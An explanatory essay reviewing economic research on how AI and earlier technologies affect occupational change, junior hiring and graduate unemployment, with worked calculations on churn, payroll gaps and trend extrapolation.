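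At those prices, answering a million such questions would have cost a firm $300,000 at the start of 2025 and $400 by the middle of 2026. The firm could now afford to run a model on every contract or email in its archive. But if a person earning $30 an hour has to spend 20 minutes checking each answer, the total cost per answer falls only from $10.30 to just over $10, or by about 3%. For work like this, a cheaper model makes little difference until it is also reliable enough to need less checking.

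## What 140 years of occupational data show

*Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (Deming, Ong and Summers, 2024) uses American census records going back to 1880 to track the mix of occupations. It finds that the mix changed more slowly in recent decades than it did for most of the previous century. We need a long record like this to judge whether recent changes in employment are unusual. The number of people who use AI does not show how quickly it is changing their jobs.

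### Calculating churn

Deming and colleagues sort jobs into about 20 broad groups, such as farming, sales and construction, and work out each group's share of employment at the start and end of a decade. Occupational churn is the sum of the changes in these shares, whether they rose or fell:

churn = Σ |share at the end − share at the start|

Sales occupations fell from 10.8% of jobs in 2012 to 9.1% in 2022, which adds 1.7 percentage points to churn. Business occupations rose from 4.4% to 5.8%, which adds another 1.4. Together these two groups contribute 3.1 points, and the other groups' changes are added the same way.

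Because the shares add up to 100%, the growing groups gain as many points as the shrinking groups lose. Churn therefore counts each move twice, once in the group that shrinks and once in the group that grows. For example, if sales and business had changed as they did, one other group had gained the remaining 0.3 points, and the rest had not changed, churn would be 3.4 points even though only 1.7% of jobs had moved between groups.

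### The most and least volatile periods

The share of American workers in farming fell from more than 40% in 1880 to about 3% in 1970. It fell by nearly 8 percentage points between 1880 and 1900, and occupational churn over that period was higher than in any decade of the computer era. The comparison is a little unfair because there are no usable data for 1890, so the earlier churn figure covers 20 years rather than 10.

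The most volatile period was 1940 to 1970. Farming's share of employment fell another 13 points, and transport's fell from 15% to 8% as cars replaced railways. Professional, office, construction and repair jobs grew. The losses in farming and transport total at least 20 points, and other occupations must have gained as much, so total churn must have been at least 40 points over the three decades, or more than 13 a decade.

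The occupational mix was more stable from 1990 to 2017 than in any other period since 1880. Frey and Osborne published their estimate of automation risk during those years.

Deming and colleagues conclude that even the most important technologies change employment over decades, which supports the case for continuity. But their long record makes it harder to call a future acceleration unprecedented. If churn returned to its 1950s level, it would be unlike anything people who started work after 1990 had seen, but still within the historical range. High churn is not always a disaster either, since American living standards rose quickly between 1940 and 1970.

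### Four signs of faster change

Deming and colleagues also found four signs that change has sped up since the calm years. One concerns jobs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

| Kind of work | Earlier | More recently |
|---|---|---|
| Low-paid and high-paid jobs | Both grew from 2000 to 2010, while middle-paid jobs shrank | From 2016 to 2022, low- and middle-paid jobs each lost about 2 points of employment share and high-paid jobs gained just over 4 |
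| Low-paid services, such as cleaning and food preparation | Grew rapidly in the 1990s and 2000s | Stalled in the early 2010s |
| STEM jobs | 6.5% of employment in 2010 | Nearly 10% in 2024 |
| Retail sales jobs | 7.5% of employment in 2013 | 5.7% in 2023 |

All four changes began before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI cannot have started them. The stall in service jobs probably has more to do with rising wages for low-paid workers, and the pandemic then cut employment in restaurants and personal care.

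Retail is the best candidate for an effect of AI, though of an older kind than generative AI. Since at least the mid-2010s, online shops have used predictive models to recommend products and decide what to stock. Output per hour in retail has recently grown by 4 to 5% a year, compared with about 2% across the economy. The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, but about a million more people stocking shelves and filling orders. Much of the work seems to have moved from the shop floor to the warehouse.

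Total churn reflects these changes. From 2010 to 2019 it was lower than in almost every decade since the 1880s, but from 2010 to 2022 it was higher than in any period since the 1970s. Most of the difference must therefore come from the three years around the pandemic. The longer period also had 12 years to accumulate changes, while most earlier figures cover ten.

Extending the period from 12 years to 14, so that it ends in 2024, raises churn only slightly. Unless churn rose by at least a sixth, as the length of the period did, the average pace per year fell. This comparison is rough because the 2024 figure comes from a different survey. Deming and colleagues leave open whether the faster pace will last.

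### What churn misses

With only 20 groups, churn can miss the disappearance of a whole occupation. Today's official classification puts telephone operators and secretaries in the same group, office and administrative support. If a town lost 100 operator jobs and gained 100 secretary jobs, churn would be zero.

Churn also does not measure changes within a job. An accountant who switches from paper ledgers to spreadsheets is still counted as an accountant. If Berger is right that AI will change work within occupations more than it moves people between them, churn could stay low even if most people's daily work changed a great deal. Churn can also overstate change, since some of the growth in management jobs probably comes from firms giving office supervisors a new title.

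Churn does not show why the mix of occupations changed. Immigration, the entry of women into paid work and longer schooling all contributed over the same 140 years. Churn also does not measure harm. It counts leaving a farm the same as changing office jobs, even though leaving a farm often meant moving to a city, which is a much greater upheaval.

Workers can also lose income in calm periods. In a comment published with a later paper on technology and jobs, the economist William Kerr cites Swedish evidence from 1986 to 2013. Workers who started in occupations that later lost at least a quarter of their jobs earned about 5% less over the following years than similar workers in other occupations. Those who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay scale could lose about 10%.

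### The Yale comparison

The Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale University, follows the mix of occupations more closely in time. It uses a dissimilarity index, which is normally half the sum of the absolute changes in shares:

D = ½ × Σ |share at the end − share at the start|

The index is therefore half of churn for the same groups and dates. In the simplified example, churn of 3.4 points gives an index of 1.7, meaning that at least 1.7% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix.

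In 2025, the lab compared the years since ChatGPT's release with similar periods after computers and the internet arrived. It found that occupational change was slightly faster this time, but that the faster change began before AI was common at work. Brookings reports that the percentages of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and that unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs.

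The lab reached a similar conclusion in its 14 October 2026 release, with another year of data. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment. Changes in the mix of occupations had still not clearly followed AI's arrival in the workplace.

This is good evidence against a large upheaval in the first four years, but much weaker evidence about the next ten, because a technology that started as slowly as computers did could still change employment greatly.

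The index can also change very little when a small group has a serious problem. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026). If those workers made up 3% of all employment, that decline would move the index by only about a third of a point, or less if older workers took some of the jobs.

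### Displacement and new tasks

Churn counts all changes in the mix of jobs alike, so it cannot show whether technology is creating work as fast as it removes it. *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, addresses this by treating production as a set of tasks, some done by people and some by machines, and separating three effects.

Suppose a firm splits its $10 million in revenue equally among ten tasks, and people do seven of them. Wages total $7 million. If a machine takes over one of the seven, total wages fall to $6 million. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect.

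The machine may also cut costs, which lets the firm lower its prices and sell more. This is the productivity effect. With people doing six tasks in ten, revenue would have to grow to about $11.7 million to bring total wages back to $7 million. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than a worker will not raise revenue that much. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so" technologies. One of their examples is the self-service checkout, which Deming and colleagues also mention.

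Finally, the reinstatement effect occurs when the firm introduces a new task that people do better than machines, such as designing products for individual customers. If this task replaces one that machines did, people again perform seven tasks in ten, and wages return to $7 million even if revenue has not grown.

Acemoglu and Restrepo used changes in workers' share of each American industry's income, adjusted for changes in wages and the cost of capital, to estimate the displacement and reinstatement effects.

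| Period | Displacement, per year | Reinstatement, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | About −0.5% | About +0.5% |
| 1987–2017 | About −0.7% | About +0.35% |

In the first period, new tasks offset automation almost exactly. In the second, automation sped up and new tasks were created more slowly. The gap between their effects, 0.35% a year, would have lowered labour demand by about a tenth over 30 years if nothing else had changed. Productivity growth also slowed, so it offset less of the loss.

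These estimates depend on the strong assumption that over any five years an industry either automates tasks or creates new ones, but not both. If an industry did both, the estimates would show only the net effect. Workers' share of income can also fall because firms gain the power to charge higher prices, even if tasks don't change.

If the estimates are roughly right, the long-run trend changed in the late 1980s. New tasks kept pace with automation in the post-war decades but fell behind over the next three. Anyone who says that AI continues the historical pattern therefore has to say which pattern they mean. The less favourable period overlaps almost completely with the years when the mix of jobs changed most slowly, so slow change does not guarantee that workers are doing well. One possible reason for the slow change is that fewer new kinds of work were drawing people away from their old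 ones.

### New kinds of work since 1940

New tasks are hard to observe, so *New Frontiers* (2024), by David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller, tracks new job titles instead. The US Census Bureau keeps a list of the job titles people give in its surveys and adds new ones as they appear. By comparing successive editions of this list, the paper estimates that about 60% of workers in 2018 had jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940.

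They also matched the new titles with patents, distinguishing innovations that automate a worker's tasks from those that augment what the worker produces. Occupations more exposed to augmentation gained more new work. Deming and colleagues explain that factory jobs were highly exposed to automation from 1940 to 1980, while office clerks were highly exposed to augmentation. Factory work shrank as a share of employment and office work grew.

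Before 1980, much new work was in factory and clerical jobs with average pay. After 1980, most of it was in well-paid professional jobs, with some in low-paid services. Autor and his co-authors also found that automation reduced demand for labour more strongly after 1980, while the effect of augmentation did not grow. This fits Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates, although it is based on patents and job titles and theirs are based on industry accounts.

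The 60% figure is reassuring about the long run but less so about rapid change. If the share of workers with 1940 titles fell at a steady rate from 100% to 40% over 78 years, it shrank by about 1.2% a year. In the hypothetical economy of 100 occupations, spreading the declines over 30 years removed 1.7% of the original jobs a year, close to that pace. Concentrating them in five years removed 10% a year. To make up that loss, new work would have to appear about eight times as fast as it did after 1940. A new title can also be a new name for old work, in which case the true historical pace was slower.

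### Linking patents to jobs

*Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer record of which jobs technology helps and harms. It compares the text of American patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation from 1850 onwards.

Official task descriptions begin only in 1939, so the researchers asked a language model with web search to list the tasks of each census occupation in each decade. It produced about 14 tasks per occupation. They then turned each task and a summary of each patent into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured how similar the lists were. They counted a task as exposed to a patent if their similarity was in roughly the top 5%. This method linked the automatic telephone exchange to telephone operators and the refrigerator to ice dealers.

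An occupation's average exposure is the mean across its tasks. The researchers also measured how unevenly exposure is spread across those tasks. Suppose two jobs each consist of four tasks. In one, 10% of new patents are relevant to each task. In the other, 40% are relevant to a single task and none to the rest. Average exposure is 10% in both, but the worker in the second job can spend more time on the three unexposed tasks.

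Employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher average exposure. An increase in average exposure of one standard deviation, a measure of how much occupations typically differ, was followed by employment growth 11 to 13 percentage points lower over a decade. The slowdown was smaller when exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, with an increase of one standard deviation in concentration offsetting 6 to 7 of those points. The relationship is weak between 1880 and 1920, when occupational records were less consistent, so most of the later analysis starts in 1910.

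Inventors might target jobs that are already short of workers, which would distort these results. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only the innovation predicted by earlier breakthroughs in other fields. For example, advances in information storage led to better computers in the 1980s and 1990s. The results were similar, which makes it more likely that technology caused the changes in employment.

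The language model's task lists are the weakest part of the method. In a published comment, the economist Christina Patterson asked a model for the tasks of a telephone operator in the 1920s and received 12, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most of these are parts of one task, connecting calls. Because the study weights every task equally, it can mistake the loss of a job's central task for smaller changes spread across many tasks. Patterson also points out that concentrated exposure may do less damage simply because it often spares the central task. In that case, workers who lose their central task to AI could not count on shifting to their remaining tasks.

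### Why AI might favour different workers

Over the twentieth century, technology mostly replaced manual work, which raised the relative demand for better-educated workers. Schmidt and colleagues found that when new technology was relevant to an occupation's cognitive tasks, the occupation grew faster from 1910 to 1970 but more slowly from 1960 to 2020. Computers had begun to replace some mental work long before generative AI. Technology relevant to tasks that involve dealing with other people had no clear effect on an occupation's growth in either period.

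To forecast the next decade, Schmidt and colleagues assume AI can fully take over cognitive tasks that require less than a year of training, and partly take over those that require one to five years. They also assume the cost of using AI for these tasks falls by about 14% a year, as the price of computers did from 1984 to 2015. Their model predicts which occupations would grow relative to others. The table shows differences in annual employment growth, in percentage points. The first row compares the fifth of employment in the most educated occupations with the fifth in the least educated, and the second compares the fifths with the most and fewest women.

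| Comparison | Actual difference, 1980–2020 | Technology's estimated part, 1980–2020 | AI's predicted effect over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most educated minus least educated | +2.0 | +0.9 | −0.65 |
| Most female minus most male | +0.8 | +1.2 | −0.53 |

The signs reverse because office jobs involve many of the cognitive tasks that the model assigns to AI, while lower-paid manual jobs involve few. The model predicts that demand, relative to middle-skill jobs, will fall by 0.59% a year for managers, 0.29% for sales staff and professionals, and 0.85% for clerks and technicians. Women hold many of the clerical jobs.

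The direction of the forecast depends largely on which tasks AI is assumed to be able to do. Using a separate set of exposure scores almost doubled the predicted fall for the most educated occupations, to 1.21% a year, but did not change its direction. The size also depends on how fast costs are assumed to fall. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls 13-fold a year, much faster than the assumed 14%, although reaching a test score is not the same as completing a piece of work.

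The model leaves out the creation of new tasks, which offset automation after the war. It also predicts only relative demand, so manual jobs could gain on office jobs whether both grew or both shrank. Kerr adds that companies are investing heavily in combining AI with robots. If this succeeds, manual workers would lose much of their predicted advantage, and he says no one could confidently predict which occupations would be most at risk.

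### Whether a change of direction is a break

If AI reversed the direction of occupational change without altering its speed, churn would not change. Suppose professional jobs gain 4 points of employment share in one decade and manual jobs lose 4, and the reverse happens in the next decade. Churn is 8 points in both decades, but the professional share goes from rising to falling, a clear break in that series.

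From 1980 to 2020, employment in the most educated occupations grew 2.0 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated, and technology accounted for 0.9 points of this gap. Schmidt and colleagues' forecast implies that the gap would narrow. If the other 1.1 points persisted and AI contributed −0.65, the most educated occupations would still grow faster, but by about 0.45 points a year, less than a quarter of the earlier gap. Churn might even fall.

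A lasting change of that size would be a break in the trend but not a tipping point, because nothing in the model makes the change reinforce itself. It also wouldn't be sudden, since technology's estimated contribution to the growth of educated occupations had already fallen from 1.2 points a year in 1950–1990 to 0.9 in 1980–2020. Still, the direction of the change may matter more than its speed to a student deciding whether to spend four years on a degree.

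Deming and colleagues found signs of faster change, but in the opposite direction from the predicted reversal. High-paid jobs gained share from 2016 to 2022 while low-paid jobs lost it. The researchers also expect AI to have a different effect from the one predicted, at least in the near term. They think it will take over tasks such as drafting business plans and writing code, which will make analysis and decision-making more valuable and lead firms to expect more of their managers and professionals.

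Both groups of researchers expect routine office work to shrink, but it has been shrinking for decades. Secretaries, typists and similar workers fell from 5.8% of American jobs in 1990 to 2.2% in 2024. Management is a better test because it has been growing. The United States had four million more managers in 2023 than in 2013, though some may only have gained a new title. A lasting decline in managers' share of jobs would support Schmidt and colleagues' forecast and reverse one of the longest trends in the record. Professional occupations, including managers, grew from less than 10% of employment in 1880 to about 45% in 2024.

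## Jobs and hiring since ChatGPT

If AI reduces the demand for office work, people looking for their first job will probably notice before managers do, because a firm can stop hiring without dismissing anyone. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study of American payroll records, is the best-known evidence that this has begun. It was first released in August 2025 and revised a year later.

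### The payroll study

ADP provides payroll services to firms that employ more than 26 million Americans. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the firms that appeared in ADP's records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of how easily a language model could automate each task, and divided the occupations into fifths.

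Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment at these firms grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three.

For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. Had their number grown as fast as in less exposed occupations, there would have been 110. The headline gap of 19% is the difference between 89 and 110 as a share of 110. Nearly half of this gap reflects growth in less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that AI removed 19% of the jobs in exposed ones. Exposed occupations employed about 57% of the age group at the start, and growth in other occupations offset much of their decline, so young workers' total employment fell by only 2%.

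By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. The original paper's estimate of 13% adjusted for changes affecting whole firms, so comparing it with 19% exaggerates how much the gap has widened. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of the payroll figures, that young workers' employment was still falling in July 2026, when it was 1.3% lower than a year earlier.

Reduced hiring, rather than dismissals, explains the gap. Since 2022, firms have hired fewer people of all ages, and fewer people have left their jobs. Among young workers, departures slowed at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed, but hiring fell further. SIEPR reports that human resources executives see AI's effects more in merged roles and avoided hiring than in layoffs.

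Pay has barely diverged between jobs more and less exposed to AI. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could observe only base salaries, and bonuses and company shares matter most in the well-paid jobs that are most exposed.

The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic classifies conversations with Claude by whether users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Young workers' employment grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment, but it was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers aged 41 to 49. A general slump in office hiring would not obviously produce this pattern.

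### Codified and tacit knowledge

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people write down and teach formally, more easily than tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. For example, a new accountant knows the rules for recording a sale, while a senior one may also know which client tends to record sales too early. Language models learn mainly from text, so they should be better at the new accountant's part of the work.

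To test this, the researchers scored each occupation on codified and tacit knowledge. The codified score depends mainly on required formal education, plus knowledge of subjects such as mathematics and law. The tacit score depends on required experience and on-the-job training, plus activities such as coaching and resolving conflicts. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in those with high tacit scores.

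The evidence on tacit knowledge is stronger than that on codified knowledge. The codified score is based mainly on education, so it partly measures whether a job employs graduates. Once the researchers controlled for the share of graduates, the relationship with tacit knowledge remained, but the one with codified knowledge was no longer statistically significant.

Learned models have overcome Polanyi's paradox in some tasks, but experienced workers still seem to know things that firms cannot extract from them. This protects those workers but doesn't help graduates, who need a first job to gain experience. Sahm raised this problem about replacing junior economists.

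### How well the gap holds up

The researchers also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth at firms in ADP's records since 2018. They then held other characteristics of the occupations constant.

| Characteristics held constant | Difference in young workers' employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
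| Share of job adverts offering remote or hybrid work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Of the three controls, education changes the estimate by far the most, and the estimate with all three is too imprecise to rule out zero. But it is unclear whether one should control for education. If AI replaces what colleges teach, the control removes part of AI's effect. If something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic, omitting the control overstates AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore give a range of 9 to 18 points. They also found that, even among jobs that few graduates do, the most exposed occupations did worse, so a problem specific to graduates cannot be the whole explanation.

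Part of the recent fall in young workers' employment in exposed occupations reversed an earlier boom. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, their employment rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations, as many office jobs continued from home early in the pandemic. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. That fall had roughly erased the earlier gain by November 2022, so a simple return to normal would not explain the further decline of about 17 points.

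The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment at ADP firms grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, a gap too small to distinguish from zero.

| Industries | Gap at ADP firms | Gap in the national survey |
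|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The two sources agree closely on the industries people usually have in mind when they worry about office jobs. Their disagreement about schools, hospitals and government may partly reflect changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey. ADP's sample contains few very small firms, so some young workers may have found jobs at firms outside it. Applying the sample's 19% figure to the whole country would probably exaggerate the problem.

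Government hiring records show a similar pattern, but the timing is again in doubt. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) summarises research by Tucker, who found that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. After adjustment, some of the decline may have started earlier. An immediate fall is also hard to attribute to AI, since firms had had little time to adopt it.

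### Why unemployment can stay flat

Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, worried that unemployment among 2026's graduates could be the highest in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this against the government's monthly household survey, looking at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year because so many start looking for work at once. They therefore compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers.

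Unemployment among young graduates did not spike, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without a degree. Official figures leave out people who want a job but have not recently looked for one, so Fairlie and Wu added these "sidelined unemployed". Including them raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

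These results are compatible with a fall in hiring. If s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find a job, the unemployment rate settles at:

u = s / (s + f)

Suppose the monthly separation rate, s, is 2% and the job-finding rate, f, is 38%, so unemployment is 5%. If both fall by a quarter, to 1.5% and 28.5%, unemployment is still 5%, but the average search lasts 3.5 months instead of 2.6. The payroll data show the same combination of fewer hires and fewer departures. This is worse for new graduates than the unemployment rate reflects, because they have no job to keep.

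A graduate who fails to get an office job may also take a job in a shop or return to college, and in either case would not count as unemployed. Even if no one did either, the effect on unemployment would be modest. If 95 of every 100 young people who want work have it, a 2% fall in their employment means about two fewer have jobs, which raises their unemployment rate from 5% to about 7%.

A rise smaller than that would be hard to detect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same monthly survey very noisy when they divided young workers by occupation. Fairlie and Wu's comparison is also more likely to show a sudden change in 2026 than a slow decline that began in 2023, because some of the earlier summers would already include the decline. Their study is good evidence against the spike that Fink feared, but weaker evidence that graduates are doing as well as before. SIEPR reports that unemployment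 among new graduates had reached 5.6% by early 2026 and that they faced their most difficult job market in years.

Economists at Anthropic also found mixed results. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) ranked occupations by their exposure to AI, combining estimates of what language models can do with records of how people use Claude and giving more weight to automated use. They found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, as in McCrory's analysis from July. But workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in those occupations, relative to unexposed ones.

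Massenkoff and McCrory describe the 14% decline as barely statistically significant. Some of these young people may have stayed in their existing jobs or chosen other careers, and surveys often record job changes wrongly. TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected a chart that had swapped the hiring rates of exposed and unexposed workers.

Classifying graduates by degree subject avoids some of these problems, because the subject stays the same whether or not they find a job in the field. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, score each subject by the jobs its graduates typically took before generative AI spread. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, argues that new research linking subjects to employment and earnings strengthens the case that AI plays a role, though the technology industry's cutbacks after over-hiring remain a possible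 cause.

### Do firms that use AI hire fewer young people?

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a more direct test than exposure scores. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark by linking survey answers to official records of each person's pay, hours and employer. The 25,000 workers who answered the survey in late 2024 came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountancy, software development and teaching.

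The researchers compared Danish workers who had taken up chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. By December 2024, chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, even among daily users. The estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 2%. Rigid employment law is unlikely to explain this result, because Danish firms can hire and dismiss workers about as easily as American ones.

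Young workers' employment fell in occupations exposed to AI in Denmark too. But it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others, even when employers also paid for the software and trained their staff. If AI were directly replacing young workers, the decline should have been larger where employers promoted chatbots.

Work had changed in ways that did not show up in the pay records. About 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with 8% elsewhere. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. The earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to affect average earnings.

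American evidence conflicts with the Danish result. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's overview, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at American firms that adopted AI, relative to firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. They identified adopters from job adverts that mention generative AI skills. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that adverts capture chatbot use, since a firm can use chatbots without advertising for specialists. But both results could be right, because a firm that recruits AI specialists may be reorganising its work much more thoroughly than one that only encourages chatbot use.

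The Danish study compares employers that adopted AI with those that did not, so it would hide the effect if non-adopters cut junior hiring because they expected to need fewer people soon. Its data also end in December 2024, a year before Karpathy handed most of his coding to agents. The study is strong evidence that early chatbots did not reduce employment where workplaces promoted them, but it does not cover what agents have done since.

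### The 1.5 million missing jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report the actual number as about 31.9 million and the expected number as about 33.4 million. The report's researchers said that the missing workers had never been hired.

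The estimate depends heavily on extending a line about seven years beyond the data used to draw it, so a small error in the slope adds up, as the following calculation shows.

| Assumed path | Jobs expected in 2026 | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| The 2005–19 path, but growing 0.3 percentage points a year faster after 2019 | 34.1 million | 2.2 million |
| The 2005–19 path | 33.4 million | 1.5 million |
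| The same path, but growing 0.3 points a year slower after 2019 | 32.7 million | 0.8 million |
| No growth after April 2023 | 32.6 million | 0.7 million |
| The 2005–19 path, but growing 0.66 points a year slower after 2019 | 31.9 million | None |

Growth in white-collar work could easily have slowed by two thirds of a percentage point a year for other reasons, such as an ageing workforce. The trend line also covers 2005 to 2019, which includes a severe recession. A line starting in the recovery would probably be steeper and imply more missing jobs.

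The fall since April 2023 is more informative because measuring it does not require a forecast. White-collar employment dropped by about 700,000 while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs, so a general slump is an unlikely cause. However, April 2023 came soon after a hiring boom, and some of the lost jobs may never have been sustainable. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring as possible causes besides AI.

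They also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. Across the whole economy, the share barely changed. This fits the payroll study, but a modest fall in the share of adverts is weak evidence of how many young people firms hired.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

Higher interest rates make borrowing and expansion more expensive for firms. Rates began to rise eight months before ChatGPT's release, so they fit the start of the hiring slowdown better than AI does. They fit its later course less well, because the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. As the table of controls shows, controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to rates hardly changed the gap. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the sensitivity measure comes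 from rate changes before 2020 that mainly affected goods-producing industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may miss the effect of the 2022 rises on office work.

The payroll results were similar when the researchers left out technology firms, and again when they left out computer occupations, so the gap doesn't seem confined to programmers. Pandemic over-hiring is still a plausible explanation for the gap at technology companies.

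Remote work is the most serious rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners learn a lot by watching the people around them, so a firm whose staff work from home has less reason to hire beginners. David Deming, the Harvard economist who co-wrote the study of occupations since 1880, thinks remote work is more likely than AI to be responsible. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), he says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, which tells him that something else is the cause. The article also cites a New York Fed analysis, which found that firms were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

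Other studies had similar results. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations with more remote work. Lambert and Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job adverts, found that remote work could account for the falling share of juniors among new hires in exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. They also found slower growth in exposed occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The disagreement therefore seems to come mostly from the data. Payroll records are a better measure of who was employed, since people choose whether to post a professional profile online.

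The two causes, remote work and generative AI, may also be connected. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. Work that a company has already moved into shared documents and chat channels is easier to hand to software. If the two causes are connected, a study that removes the effect of remote work may also remove part of AI's effect.

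Deming's timing argument rules out ChatGPT as the original cause of the decline, but not as a reason it continued. According to Employ America, a research group that does not blame AI for graduates' difficulties, recent graduates' employment rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than that of all workers in the summer of 2021. This advantage shrank by 0.6 points in the little over a year before ChatGPT's release and by another point in the following year. The decline therefore began before ChatGPT's release but accelerated afterwards. AI was still rare at work in 2023, so something else probably caused most of the acceleration too.

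The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* points out that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are far more likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. This suggests that a common cause, such as weak hiring in general, explains much of the rise. AI may still have added to the problem, including for young people without degrees, because some jobs that don't require one, such as clerical and customer service work, are exposed too.

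### What a break and a trend would each predict

Several of these findings are compatible with either account.

| | Sudden break caused by AI | Earlier trend continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between exposed and less exposed young workers | Widens faster after firms adopt AI | Keeps widening at its earlier pace |
| Firms that cut junior hiring most | Those that rely most on AI | No connection with AI use |
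| Response to much better models | Cuts speed up | No change of pace |
| Growing total employment | Possible | Possible |
| Flat unemployment | Possible | Possible |
| Fewer hires but few dismissals | Possible | Possible |

The pace at which the gap grew is more useful evidence than its size, because a slow trend can also produce a large gap if it lasts long enough. The gap grew from nothing in November 2022 to 15% in July 2025, or between five and six percentage points a year. It grew by about four points in the next 11 months, no faster than before, even though AI agents improved greatly during that time. So far there is no sign of a tipping point, though firms may need more time to respond.

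The longer series gives a similar result. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between mid-2020 and November 2022, or a little over five points a year. It has since fallen by about another 17 points, or a little under five a year. Measured from mid-2020, the trend shows no break at ChatGPT's release.

That line is a strange baseline, however, because its first part was a return to normal after an emergency. If 2018–19 was normal, the fall should have stopped in late 2022, and the next three and a half years were a clear departure from the trend. The change since 2022 therefore needs a new cause, even though its pace matches the earlier fall. AI and remote work are the leading candidates. Comparing firms should separate their effects, but so far this has given opposite answers in Denmark and the United States.

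## Whether automating thought differs from automating calculation and memory

Hiring figures don't measure whether people who use AI become worse at thinking without it. A student or a junior accountant could hand in better work this year but understand less of it.

Psychologists call it cognitive offloading when people use a tool, even a shopping list, to do some of their remembering, calculating or reasoning. People who expect continuity see generative AI as the latest such tool and point out that worries about these tools are ancient. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects to the invention of writing because people who rely on it will stop using their memories. Later critics raised similar objections to calculators, search engines and satellite navigation.

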